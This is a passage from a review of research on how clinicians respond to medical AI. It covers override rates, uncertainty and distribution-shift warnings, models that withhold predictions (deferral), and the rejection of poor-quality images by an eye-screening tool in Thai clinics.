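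It may also be reasonable for radiologists to override alerts at a higher rate than clearances. If one patient in ten has a clot, a detector that catches 90% of clots and clears 98% of other scans is wrong in 17% of its alerts and 1% of its clearances. Radiologists who overrode it at about those rates could be correcting all of its errors or overriding the wrong cases. Per 1,000 scans, the radiologists rejected 17 alerts and diagnosed 16 clots despite a clearance, so the two kinds of override were almost equally common.

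Radiologists with very different habits also rejected alerts at the same rate. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image attached to an alert. The group that did this for an average of 8% of alerts and the group that did it for 45% each rejected about 19% of alerts, while a group in between rejected only 9%. The first group may have ignored the alerts, and the second may have examined them critically. Alerts usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so some apparent overrides may be diagnoses made without considering the alert.

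Repeat scans within 30 days offer a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the detector was right, but only 3.8% of patients had one. The percentages imply that about 26 of these patients had an alert that the radiologist had rejected. On the second scan, the radiologist and the detector both found a clot in 31% of them and both found none in 65%. A second scan doesn't show whether the first decision was mistaken, because a clot can form or dissolve in a month and patients who return are unlikely to be typical.

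Clinicians often override older kinds of alert. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which they overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper proposes using overrides to train clinical AI, rather than dismissing them as noise or failure as is usual, because each one records what an expert preferred for a particular patient. But that preference may be wrong. In the ear study, two-thirds of the diagnoses clinicians reached by rejecting the AI were incorrect, and a model trained to imitate them would learn those mistakes. An override is useful training data only if it is recorded with the reason for it and what later happened to the patient.

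### Vignettes, simulated AI and months of practice

Wrong outputs were far more common in the experiments than they would be from a good product. They made up 30% of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's experiment and 47% of the cases in Taib's. Frequent errors could make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiments may understate automation bias. They may also overstate it, because a participant in an online survey cannot examine the patient or order another test, and a careless answer harms no one.

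The set-up matters too. Wrong suggestions did little harm in Groh's experiment on skin disease, where doctors entered their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or ones with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The strongest evidence of benefit in the review comes from randomised trials in breast screening and colonoscopy. Those trials measured average results with working systems, so they don't show how clinicians would cope if a system became less accurate.

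Clinicians who use a tool for months may learn its weaknesses, whereas the participants had only just started using it. The falling rejection rate for pulmonary embolism alerts is consistent with this. But many radiologists would have had few alerts to learn from. The median radiologist signed about five of these scans a month, and the detector reported a clot on 11% of all scans, or about seven alerts a year for that radiologist. Radiologists at the 95th percentile signed about 30 scans a month and would have had about 39 alerts a year.

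To learn a tool's faults, readers also have to find out when it was wrong. In breast screening, further tests can expose a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may not be found for years. Readers can therefore learn to dismiss a tool's typical false alarms much sooner than they learn which cancers it misses. Taib's readers had only limited exposure to AI, so their better handling of false alarms must have had other causes. Months of practice could still widen the difference between how readers handle false alarms and how they handle missed cancers.

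In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced readers used to a good AI may overlook changes after a software update to the mammography machine or the AI. She recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of images representative of each hospital's patients. Such tests would measure the model's error rate directly, unlike the override rate or a clinician's impression of the tool.

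## Showing the warning: experiments with physicians and lay users

Testing an AI regularly on a separate set of images, as Clauser recommends, can show that it has become less accurate, but not which current patients it has misjudged. For that, clinicians need warnings on individual cases. A radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Several research groups have built displays that signal doubt and tested them on physicians or the public. The displays often changed how much people trusted a model, but there is much less evidence that they improved decisions, partly because several of the experiments didn't measure decisions.

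### Four alerts on chest X-rays

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed mock-ups of a pneumonia detector to four radiologists and four other physicians. Each chest X-ray came with the AI's answer, its confidence (from 50% to 100%) and, if the answer was pneumonia, a heatmap. Some also had an alert, a short phrase with a coloured box around the item it referred to. The box was green for high confidence and red for all other alerts.

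| Alert | When it appeared | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Confidence of 97–99% | All but one participant |
| Low confidence | Confidence of 53–55% | All four non-radiologists; radiologists were divided |
| Unusual explanation | Heatmap focused outside the lungs | Three non-radiologists; the least popular alert overall |
| Unfamiliar input | Film that looked like a child's | All four non-radiologists, but only one radiologist |

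The last alert is the closest to a flag for distribution shift, but the researchers picked the films by hand instead of using a detector. A nurse confirmed that the films looked like children's. Four participants said the alert had led them to disregard the AI. A fifth called it a nuisance, like the AI making an excuse for itself, and a sixth thought a reader needed only the confidence figure.

Disregarding the AI was not clearly the right response, because each participant saw this alert on two films, and the AI was correct on one and wrong on the other. Radensky and colleagues asked participants for their opinions of the alerts but did not measure whether the alerts improved decisions.

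The researchers suggest that non-radiologists liked the alerts more than radiologists did because they rely more on the AI. Another possible reason is that radiologists can see that a film is a child's without being told. An alert about something they can't see on the film, such as new scanner software, might be more useful to them, but the study did not include one.

Some participants also drew unintended conclusions from the heatmap alert. One thought the wording suggested that the case was exceptional and the AI had reached a brilliant conclusion. Another trusted the AI more after the alert, because it had at least detected that its heatmap was probably in the wrong place. That reaction is understandable, but it could cause harm if the added trust carries over to cases where the AI fails without an alert.

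The researchers kept only the high- and low-confidence alerts for a second study, so it did not test the unfamiliar-input alert. Thirty-three radiologists each judged nine X-rays with an AI that gave alerts and nine with one that did not. They rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale, saw the AI's answer and then rated their suspicion again. The alerts did not measurably change how far the second rating moved towards the truth, whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists did not clearly prefer either version.

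The alerts had little room to improve accuracy because the cases were easy. To be sure of the correct answers, Radensky and colleagues used only X-rays on which five expert radiologists agreed. On the X-rays with very high or low confidence, participants were right about seven times in eight before they saw the AI's answer. Each comparison used one X-ray per radiologist with the alert and one without, so only about four of the 33 radiologists would have started with an error to correct.

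Both versions also displayed the AI's confidence as a number, such as "51%" or "99%", so the coloured alert mostly repeated what the radiologist could already read. The study therefore tested the effect of adding an alert to a visible number and did not test the effect of showing the number.

### A familiarity score for the public

Park and colleagues turned the output of their out-of-distribution detectors into a score from 0 to 100 and showed it to 192 lay people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They chose lay people because users of health apps collect their own photographs and recordings, and may submit poor or irrelevant ones. Each participant saw 24 simulated results for skin lesions, lung sounds and movement, half of them with the score. For each result, participants said how much they trusted it and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

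The researchers describe the rescaling roughly as follows. Let *s* be the detector's raw score, with higher values for more familiar inputs. Let *t* be the threshold that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and *m* the highest score among familiar inputs.

- If *s* is at least *t*, the displayed score is 90 + 10(*s* − *t*)/(*m* − *t*).
- If *s* is below *t*, it is 90 − 90(*t* − *s*)/(*m* − *t*), and any negative result becomes 0.

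Suppose *t* is 20 and *m* is 30. A raw score of 25 becomes 95, a raw score of 19 becomes 81, and anything at or below 10 becomes 0. Each raw point changes the displayed score by 1 point above the threshold and 9 points below it, so the displayed scores of flagged inputs quickly fall well below those of inputs that passed.

Park and colleagues call this number a "confidence score", but it measures how familiar the input is, not how likely the diagnosis is to be correct. With the Mahalanobis detector, for example, more than half of the recordings from the other stethoscope would have scored 90 or more, although the model was nearly always wrong about such recordings. An ambiguous mole could also get a high score because the training data contained many ambiguous moles.

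In Radensky's mock-ups, "confidence" instead meant how sure the model was of its answer. A clinician who used both tools could easily confuse the two meanings. A label such as "similarity to training data" would be clearer. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most clinical systems have a related problem because they merge unavoidable uncertainty about the patient with gaps in what the model learned, although the two call for different responses.

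The table shows how much the score affected participants' answers. The effect size, *r*, comes from a test that compares each person's answers with and without the score, and is not a correlation between the score and trust. By convention, an *r* of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

| Results shown | Effect on trust (*r*) | Effect on willingness to act (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.393 | 0.178 |
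| High score | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Low score | 0.317 | 0.158 |
| Images | 0.436 | 0.225 |
| Audio | 0.384 | 0.173 |
| Motion | 0.361 | 0.133 |

The effect on willingness to act was less than half the effect on trust. High scores also had a larger effect than low ones, so the display worked better as reassurance than as a warning. This is worrying when inputs differ only slightly from the training data, because about 90% of the skin images from the other collection would have received a reassuring score.

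The experiment does not show whether anyone made better decisions. The situations were hypothetical, and the researchers asked whether people would act, not whether acting was correct. Participants may also have distrusted some results because the input looked wrong. Park and colleagues suggest assigning scores at random to separate the effect of the input's appearance from that of the score.

The participants did learn something about what the models could handle. After each type of data, they saw five new examples and picked those they expected to get a high score. Their choices overlapped with the correct ones by 0.75 for images, 0.66 for audio and 0.64 for motion. The overlap is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either, so someone who picked the two correct examples and one wrong one would get 0.67. This learning could be useful in practice, because a person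 who understands why a photograph scored badly can take a better one.

### Telling people what a model learned from

A developer can also describe the training data and let users judge which cases fit it, instead of flagging single cases. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested this in *Misplaced Trust* with 175 adults and two non-medical tasks: telling similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judging which of two photographs contained more people. Some questions came with an AI recommendation, and half of these were wrong. Some also came with short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy and the prediction in question.

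Without a recommendation, people were right 59% of the time on animals and 72% on crowds. A wrong recommendation lowered both figures by 36 percentage points. The videos did not help. When people had to watch all of them, they followed the recommendation about 8 points more often on crowds than when they saw only the recommendation. The increase on animals was 4 points, which could have been due to chance. Those who watched the training-data video during a question were more likely to accept wrong recommendations that looked normal.

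People did respond to oddities they could see for themselves. In the crowd task, they rejected 41% of wrong recommendations when a photograph was dark, blurred or otherwise abnormal, compared with 30% when nothing looked unusual, though they followed most of the wrong recommendations either way.

The videos described the training data in general without pointing out when a particular photograph differed from it, so viewers had to notice this themselves. The experiment therefore shows little about how well a case-by-case flag would work, but it is good evidence against relying on a leaflet about the training data instead. Such information may even reassure people. Clinicians in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* worried less about bias because the model had learned from the data they themselves used, which is reasonable only as long as the patients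 and the way of recording them stay the same.

### More trust in the same outlines

An uncertainty map colours the parts of an image where a model's output is uncertain. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such maps for a model that outlines infected tissue on spinal MRI scans. They ran the model many times on each scan, randomly switching off parts of the model each time. The map showed high uncertainty at points that some runs marked as lesion and others did not.

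Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans from two hospitals that had supplied no training data, and they saw the map on half of the scans. Their average trust was 3.8 out of 5 with the map and 3.2 without it. They took 39 seconds per scan with the map and 45 without it. Residents' trust rose most, by 0.9 points.

A third of the outlines were of low quality by design. A good warning should raise trust in the accurate outlines and lower it in the bad ones, but Duan and colleagues report only average trust. The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher with the map (3.7 out of 5) than without it (3.4), although the map does not change the outlines and the two sets of scans were similar. This suggests some of the extra trust came from the display itself.

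The study reports that the map highlighted the faulty region in 80% of cases where the AI had plainly failed, but this figure doesn't measure whether physicians noticed or corrected the errors. Physicians also spent less time on review, which may be because they went straight to the doubtful areas or because they looked less carefully at the rest. Duan and colleagues propose letting scans with low average uncertainty go on to automatic measurement, but about one in ten of the scans below their threshold had an unreliable outline.

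### Overrides without clinicians

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that their framework cut the rate at which clinicians overrode an AI from 87.64% to 33.29%. No clinician made any of these decisions. The researchers had a language model produce diagnoses from 6,689 old hospital records, then used a formula to decide which ones counted as overridden:

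score = *w*₁ × confidence + *w*₂ × similarity + *w*₃ × length

Confidence is the model's own rating of its diagnosis. Similarity measures how close the diagnosis is to the one in the patient's record, and the length component is higher for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. A diagnosis counted as overridden if its score fell below a threshold. The override rate fell from 87.64% because the settings were adjusted, so the drop shows only that a different rule rejects fewer diagnoses.

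The rule can also accept confident mistakes. When the model rates its own explanation as highly transparent, the rule gives confidence a weight of 0.5, similarity to the recorded diagnosis 0.3 and length 0.2, with a threshold of 0.55. A diagnosis with a confidence of 0.8, a similarity of only 0.1 and a suitable length scores 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.63, so the rule accepts it. It would accept a model's confident errors on unfamiliar patients in the same way. The rule could not work at the bedside, because the similarity term requires the clinician's diagnosis, which the AI is supposed to help reach. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the rule with physicians' real overrides in later work.

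### Numbers, lists, reasons and examples

The simplest way to show an AI's confidence is as a percentage. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians judge breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 81% of the time. When the AI's stated confidence was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence figure.

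The researchers also conclude that high AI confidence made clinicians slightly less accurate, but this probably rests on a misprint. Their table shows accuracy falling by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (*p* = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (*p* = 0.675). If those *p*-values are correct, the first estimate is about 30 times as precise as the second. The two estimates for trust are about equally precise, and swapping the *p*-values for accuracy makes those two estimates about equally precise too. If the values were swapped, clinicians were less accurate when the AI's confidence was low, perhaps because those images were harder, and there is no evidence that high confidence reduced accuracy.

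A list of possible answers can convey uncertainty without a number. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reports experiments with 120 people in which such lists helped more than a single best answer, although very long lists were unhelpful. But a list can include only conditions the model was trained to recognize, so it doesn't alert the reader to a disease that was missing from the training data.

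Explaining why a model is uncertain can tell a clinician what to check. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung-cancer model that wrongly gave a positive result for a 71-year-old smoker. The paper's method put the overall uncertainty at 0.92 and attributed more than half of it to the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that a yes or no was not enough and that one must know how much the man smokes.

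In a small test of the same method, five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells. With only an uncertainty score to guide them, they agreed with the model in 12 of 30 answers about cells it had misclassified. Half of those misclassifications had low uncertainty scores, which were misleading. The researchers then highlighted the parts of each cell that contributed to the uncertainty. The highlighting tended to lower the experts' confidence in the wrong classifications with high scores, but in four answers about those with low scores, it made them more confident in the mistake. The test did not include a comparison with experts who saw no score.

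Showing example images has been less successful. A longer version of Radensky's unfamiliar-input alert included typical images from the training data, with and without pneumonia. None of the eight physicians described them as useful, though three thought such images might help with rarer diseases or help junior doctors. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely, in which explanations that used examples did not affect trust.

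In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians used a conversational AI to diagnose lung diseases, with its decisions explained in different formats. They gave highlighted text the highest trust ratings and found decision trees the least mentally demanding, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy.

The most promising format for a distribution shift warning seems to be a short statement of the mismatch, such as "This film appears to be a child's, and the tool was tested only on adults." Unlike a bare number or a red box, it gives the clinician something to verify. Radensky and colleagues suggest adding a recommendation to retrain the model on similar data, but that would be more useful to the hospital than to a doctor with a patient waiting.

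### From less trust to better decisions

A warning can reduce clinicians' trust in a model as intended without improving accuracy, because setting the model aside helps only where the clinician is more accurate. Suppose the model is right in 70 of 100 flagged cases, and the warning leads clinicians to use their own judgement in 20 of them without telling them which of the model's answers are wrong. The model would be right in about 14 of those 20. If clinicians are right in 85% of them, three more patients get a correct diagnosis. If clinicians are also right in 70%, only the time spent changes, and if they are right in 60%, two more patients get a wrong diagnosis.

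The second and third outcomes are realistic. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested people on three prediction tasks with examples unlike the AI's training data. People working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone, but the gap was smaller than on examples similar to the training data.

The benefit of a useful warning is hard to confirm in an experiment. If a warning raised accuracy on flagged cases from 70% to 73%, a simple trial would need about 3,500 readings of flagged cases with the warning and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Radensky's comparisons had 33 of each. Small experiments can detect a change in trust much more easily, which may be one reason so many of them report trust.

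The benefit of a warning also depends on how much clinicians already relied on the model. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct advice in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569). A perfect warning could have prevented at most 82 harmful switches, but the dermatologists did not switch to correct advice in 1,245 cases. They might have benefited more from a good reason to trust the AI than from a warning.

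Stated trust can move in the opposite direction from behaviour, as in the strep-throat experiment, where more agreement with the AI went together with lower stated trust. A hospital evaluating a warning should therefore compare staff decisions before and after the warning with the final diagnosis, rather than ask staff whether they find it reassuring.

### Too many warnings

Three of Radensky's eight physicians named at least one alert when asked what had slowed them down. Eight of the 26 X-rays carried an alert, far more than a hospital should expect, but the session lasted only about 50 minutes. Alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to frequent warnings, may take weeks to develop, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to measure it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts and others in which they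 accepted wrong AI advice.

False flags are likely to make fatigue worse. In the spinal tuberculosis study, 29% of the flagged scans had an acceptable outline. That share would be higher in a hospital with fewer bad outlines, just as most flags are false when unfamiliar scans are rare. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but lets more errors through. At a stricter setting, Duan's method had 21% false flags but caught 76% of the unreliable outlines instead of 84%.

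Park and colleagues showed a familiarity score on every case. This avoids interruptions, but a busy clinician may stop reading a number that is nearly always above 90. Software can instead make the user stop and think before accepting a suggestion. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted a deliberate review. Such prompts take time, so they suit rare warnings better than frequent ones.

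The cause of a mismatch also affects who should receive the warning. If a scanner upgrade makes every image from one machine unfamiliar to the model, a flag on each scan does not help a radiologist decide which patients need a closer look. A single message to the hospital's AI committee, which can recalibrate or suspend the model, would be more useful. If a photograph is blurred or shows the wrong part of the body, the warning should go to the person who took it, who can retake it while the patient is still there. Flags for the reading clinician make most sense for isolated problems that nobody could fix earlier.

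Physicians also disagree about whether the AI's answer should stay on screen beside such a flag. Radensky and colleagues asked six of their participants, and two said they would rather have no suggestion when the AI was less reliable.

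## Withholding the prediction: what clinicians do when the model abstains

Software can withhold a doubtful answer instead of showing it with a warning, and two of Radensky's physicians wanted it to do so. Researchers call this selective prediction, or abstention, and it leaves the case to the clinician. The clinician then cannot copy a wrong answer, but knowing that the model abstained can still affect the decision. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, those who learned that a model had withheld a prediction left more ill patients untreated than clinicians working without AI.

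### The assumption behind most simulations

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. A hospital could use such a model in two ways. The model could decide alone on the cases it keeps and send the rest to a clinician, or the clinician could decide every case and receive no advice on some of them. In the first arrangement, the accuracy of the whole system is

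accuracy = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *c*

where *r* is the share of cases the model withholds, *a* is its accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *c* is the clinicians' accuracy on the cases they receive. If the model withholds 20% of cases and is right on 95% of the others, and clinicians are right on 80% of those they receive, the system is right 92% of the time.

Researchers usually take *c* from records of clinicians who read the same cases without AI. They assume that clinicians who are told of a deferral decide as they would without AI. If being told lowered *c* from 80% to 73%, the system's accuracy would be 90.6%, lower than the simulation predicts. Jabbour and colleagues note that nobody had checked the assumption in tasks where a clinician must answer several questions about one patient.

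### Two simulated systems

CoDoC, a deferral system from Google and DeepMind, relies on this assumption. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a small program that runs on top of an existing diagnostic model. Its only input from the model is the score for each image, so it can work with a commercial product whose internals are secret. Training it requires past cases with the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each.

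For each possible score, CoDoC estimates whether deferring does more good than harm. Suppose the model reports disease because the score is above its threshold. Deferring then changes the result only if the clinician clears the patient, which is good for a healthy patient and bad for an ill one:

advantage of deferring = (1 − *λ*) × *h* − *λ* × *d*

Here *h* is the share of all healthy people who have this score and whom clinicians clear, and *d* is the corresponding share of all people with the disease. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. CoDoC defers when the advantage is positive. Below the threshold the signs reverse, because deferring then changes the decision only if the clinician reports disease.

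Suppose that for one range of scores *h* is 1.8% and *d* is 1%. With equal weights, the advantage of deferring is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 percentage points, so CoDoC defers to the clinician. If the hospital puts a weight of 0.8 on sensitivity, the advantage is 0.36 − 0.8 = −0.44 points, and the model's report of disease stands. Because past cases include few cancers (243 in the British training set), CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid fitting chance patterns.

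Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. When the hardest cases went to the usual double reading, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% when people read every mammogram. Human readings fell by about two-thirds. They reported 25% fewer false positives, although the two specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

No reader received a case from CoDoC. The researchers used decisions that readers had made between 2012 and 2015, when people read every woman's images, which is why Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical. In real use, readers would see only about a third of the mammograms and would know that software had classed them as difficult. If this led readers to recall an extra 2.4% of the healthy women in that third, the gain in specificity would disappear.

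CoDoC also needs a score that separates the cases where clinicians do better from those where the model does. In tests on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial tuberculosis products. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the score could have helped significantly.

A distribution shift can break an existing link between score and error. After the scanner upgrade in Grampian, a mammogram that would once have scored about 0.27 scored about 0.43. A rule that deferred on scores between 0.2 and 0.35 would have missed many of the borderline women it was meant to catch, and the model would have recalled them without deferring. Dvijotham and colleagues describe CoDoC as robust to several forms of shift, but for one of their two American datasets they retrained it on 7,074 local exams, more than most hospitals could collect soon after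 an upgrade.

The other simulation began with a real experiment in which forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of 200 knees, with and without AI. The AI improved their diagnoses overall, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made while using it, and the bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise. The researchers found a range of AI outputs especially likely to mislead clinicians, and estimated that hiding those outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. Jabbour and colleagues cite this 2023 work as an example of simulated evaluation. The 41.7% is a prediction about what clinicians would do, and it could be too high or too low.

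### Clinicians treating acute respiratory failure

To test the assumption directly, Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each read nine cases based on real patients. As in the group's earlier experiment with deliberately biased models, the patients had acute respiratory failure, and clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. This time they also decided whether to give the standard treatment for each disease (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, respectively). A patient could have any combination of the three diseases, or none.

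Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for every disease. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral was not a prediction that the disease was present or absent.

The table covers only the patients and diseases for which the model was mostly wrong. Clinicians in the third column did not see the model's predictions for these cases.

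| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnoses made in error | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the diseases that needed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues consider undertreatment the more worrying error because it may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

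The paper's title describes this as an increase in false negatives, which is true only in comparison with no AI. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed almost exactly as many treatments. So a hospital that already uses the model would have little reason to keep showing bad predictions for fear of undertreatment. But a hospital deciding whether to introduce an abstaining model has to consider the extra missed treatments.

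The evidence for the partial recovery in accuracy is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers compared each AI group only with the baseline, so they did not test the difference between 50% and 55%. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. Everyone also worked without AI first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of any change from the baseline.

Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had preregistered as their main outcome, recovered almost completely, from 53% to 62%, so the simulators' assumption looks roughly right on that measure. But clinicians who received deferrals missed more diagnoses than the baseline and made fewer false ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Neither change was statistically significant for diagnosis, whereas the rise in missed treatments was.

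Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. For example, a patient might have both heart failure and pneumonia, while the screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia. The clinician may attribute the breathlessness to heart failure and give diuretics without also treating the pneumonia. If the second explanation is right, hiding all three scores might cause fewer misses than hiding one, but the experiment did not test this.

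### Earlier experience with decision support

The 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool accounted for most of the undertreatment. Their false negative rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model abstained. Among the 78 who had used one, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%, and their accuracy returned to its baseline of 61%.

This comparison was exploratory, and the study was too small to test it. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession probably doesn't explain the difference, because physicians as a whole recovered only two points of accuracy when the model withheld its wrong predictions. The question about experience also covered any decision support tool, including the many that follow simple rules and never abstain. Training in what a deferral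 means could still help, but this result does not show that it would.

### What an imperfect detector would withhold

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so that they could study how clinicians react to deferrals separately from the quality of a detector. In a hospital, software would have to identify likely errors without knowing the diagnoses. The researchers deliberately withheld a few correct predictions too, and about 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong. According to the main text, every wrong prediction was withheld, but the appendix gives an accuracy of 91% for the 107 that remained visible, which implies that about ten of them were wrong. Even so, the selection was far better than could be expected from any of the detectors tested on medical images.

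Selective prediction did well under these favourable conditions. In cases where the model was mostly right, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the selective prediction group. Selective prediction withheld 28 of the study's 135 predictions. Weighted by these proportions, overall accuracy was about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with selective prediction.

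The same figures give a rough idea of how good a detector must be. Withholding a wrong prediction raised accuracy by 5 points, from 50% to 55%. Withholding a right one would lower it by about 5 points, from 81% to 76%, if clinicians then decided as they do without AI. On these numbers, abstaining helps only if more than half of the withheld predictions are wrong. If a deferral also lowered accuracy by 7 points on the easier questions that the AI got right, as it appeared to on the harder ones, about 70% of the withheld predictions would have to be wrong.

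A detector of unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to reach either figure by itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the stronger detector flagged 68, and the model was wrong on about eight of them (12%). Hiding the output on all 68 would also deprive clinicians of about 60 correct answers.

### Hiding or showing the answer on wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues compared abstaining with flagging more directly, although their participants were 198 lay people looking for animals in photographs from the Serengeti. Motion-triggered cameras there take many pictures of empty grassland, and a model sorts them. The model deferred 1% of the images. It was right on about 98% of the images it kept and 58% of those it deferred. Each participant judged 80 deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on half.

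Participants learned that the model had deferred on some images, saw its prediction on others, and received both messages or neither on the rest. Bondi and colleagues report the two accuracies in the top row of this table, and their averages imply those in the bottom row.

| Participants' accuracy | No notice of the deferral | Notice of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
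| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

In the lower right cell, the answer is flagged as doubtful but still shown. People scored about three points higher when the answer was hidden and they were told that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the deferral expected a hard image and concentrated more.

The predictions did more harm than good because people and the model tended to find the same images difficult. Seeing the model's answer raised participants' accuracy by only 5.1 points when the model was right, because most already agreed with it. It lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when the model was wrong, because they were less sure and easier to mislead. By these figures, hiding the predictions for a set of images is better if the model is wrong on more than about 37% of them. This threshold is lower than the one implied by the clinical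 experiment, but still far above the error rate on most flagged scans.

Notice of a deferral made lay people more accurate on photographs, but clinicians who received one were no more accurate than without AI and missed more treatments. The tasks differed in many ways; for example, each photograph required only one answer, so no other prediction was on the screen to distract from the deferred question. Bondi and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for other data or for experts, although the notice did help the two Serengeti specialists who took the same survey. Both experiments count against the simulations' assumption that people behave as if the model did not exist when it defers.

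### Refused photographs in Thai eye clinics

Google's test of an eye-screening tool in Thailand shows what can happen when a model abstains and no specialist is present. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a result could take ten weeks, while the AI could in principle give one in ten minutes.

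The model had learned from high-quality photographs, and its developers had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The threshold protects patients from a confident answer about a photograph unlike the training data. In the clinics, the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) mentions blur and dark areas that might hide parts of the retina. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the software had to upload each image. One nurse said only ten patients could be screened in the first two hours of a morning.

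For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They describe a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce. The threshold may have been sensible for the model, but the camera and the room caused images of ordinary patients to fall below it.

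When the tool rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when the tool rejected images in which they saw no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that the nurses also worried about the time, cost and travel the new process might mean for patients.

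The nurses may have been wrong about some refused images. An eye disease such as cataract can itself make the photograph unclear, so some of these patients did need an examination. But there are too few specialists to see all of them. If Thailand met its target and the tool refused one patient in five, there would be about 540,000 refusals a year, or 2,700 for each retinal specialist.

During the study, the team changed the rule. The tool abstained as often as before, but eye specialists now reviewed the photographs it refused, together with the patient's medical records, before deciding whether the patient had to travel. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety. The team also considered training nurses to judge borderline images themselves and adapting the model to imperfect photographs.

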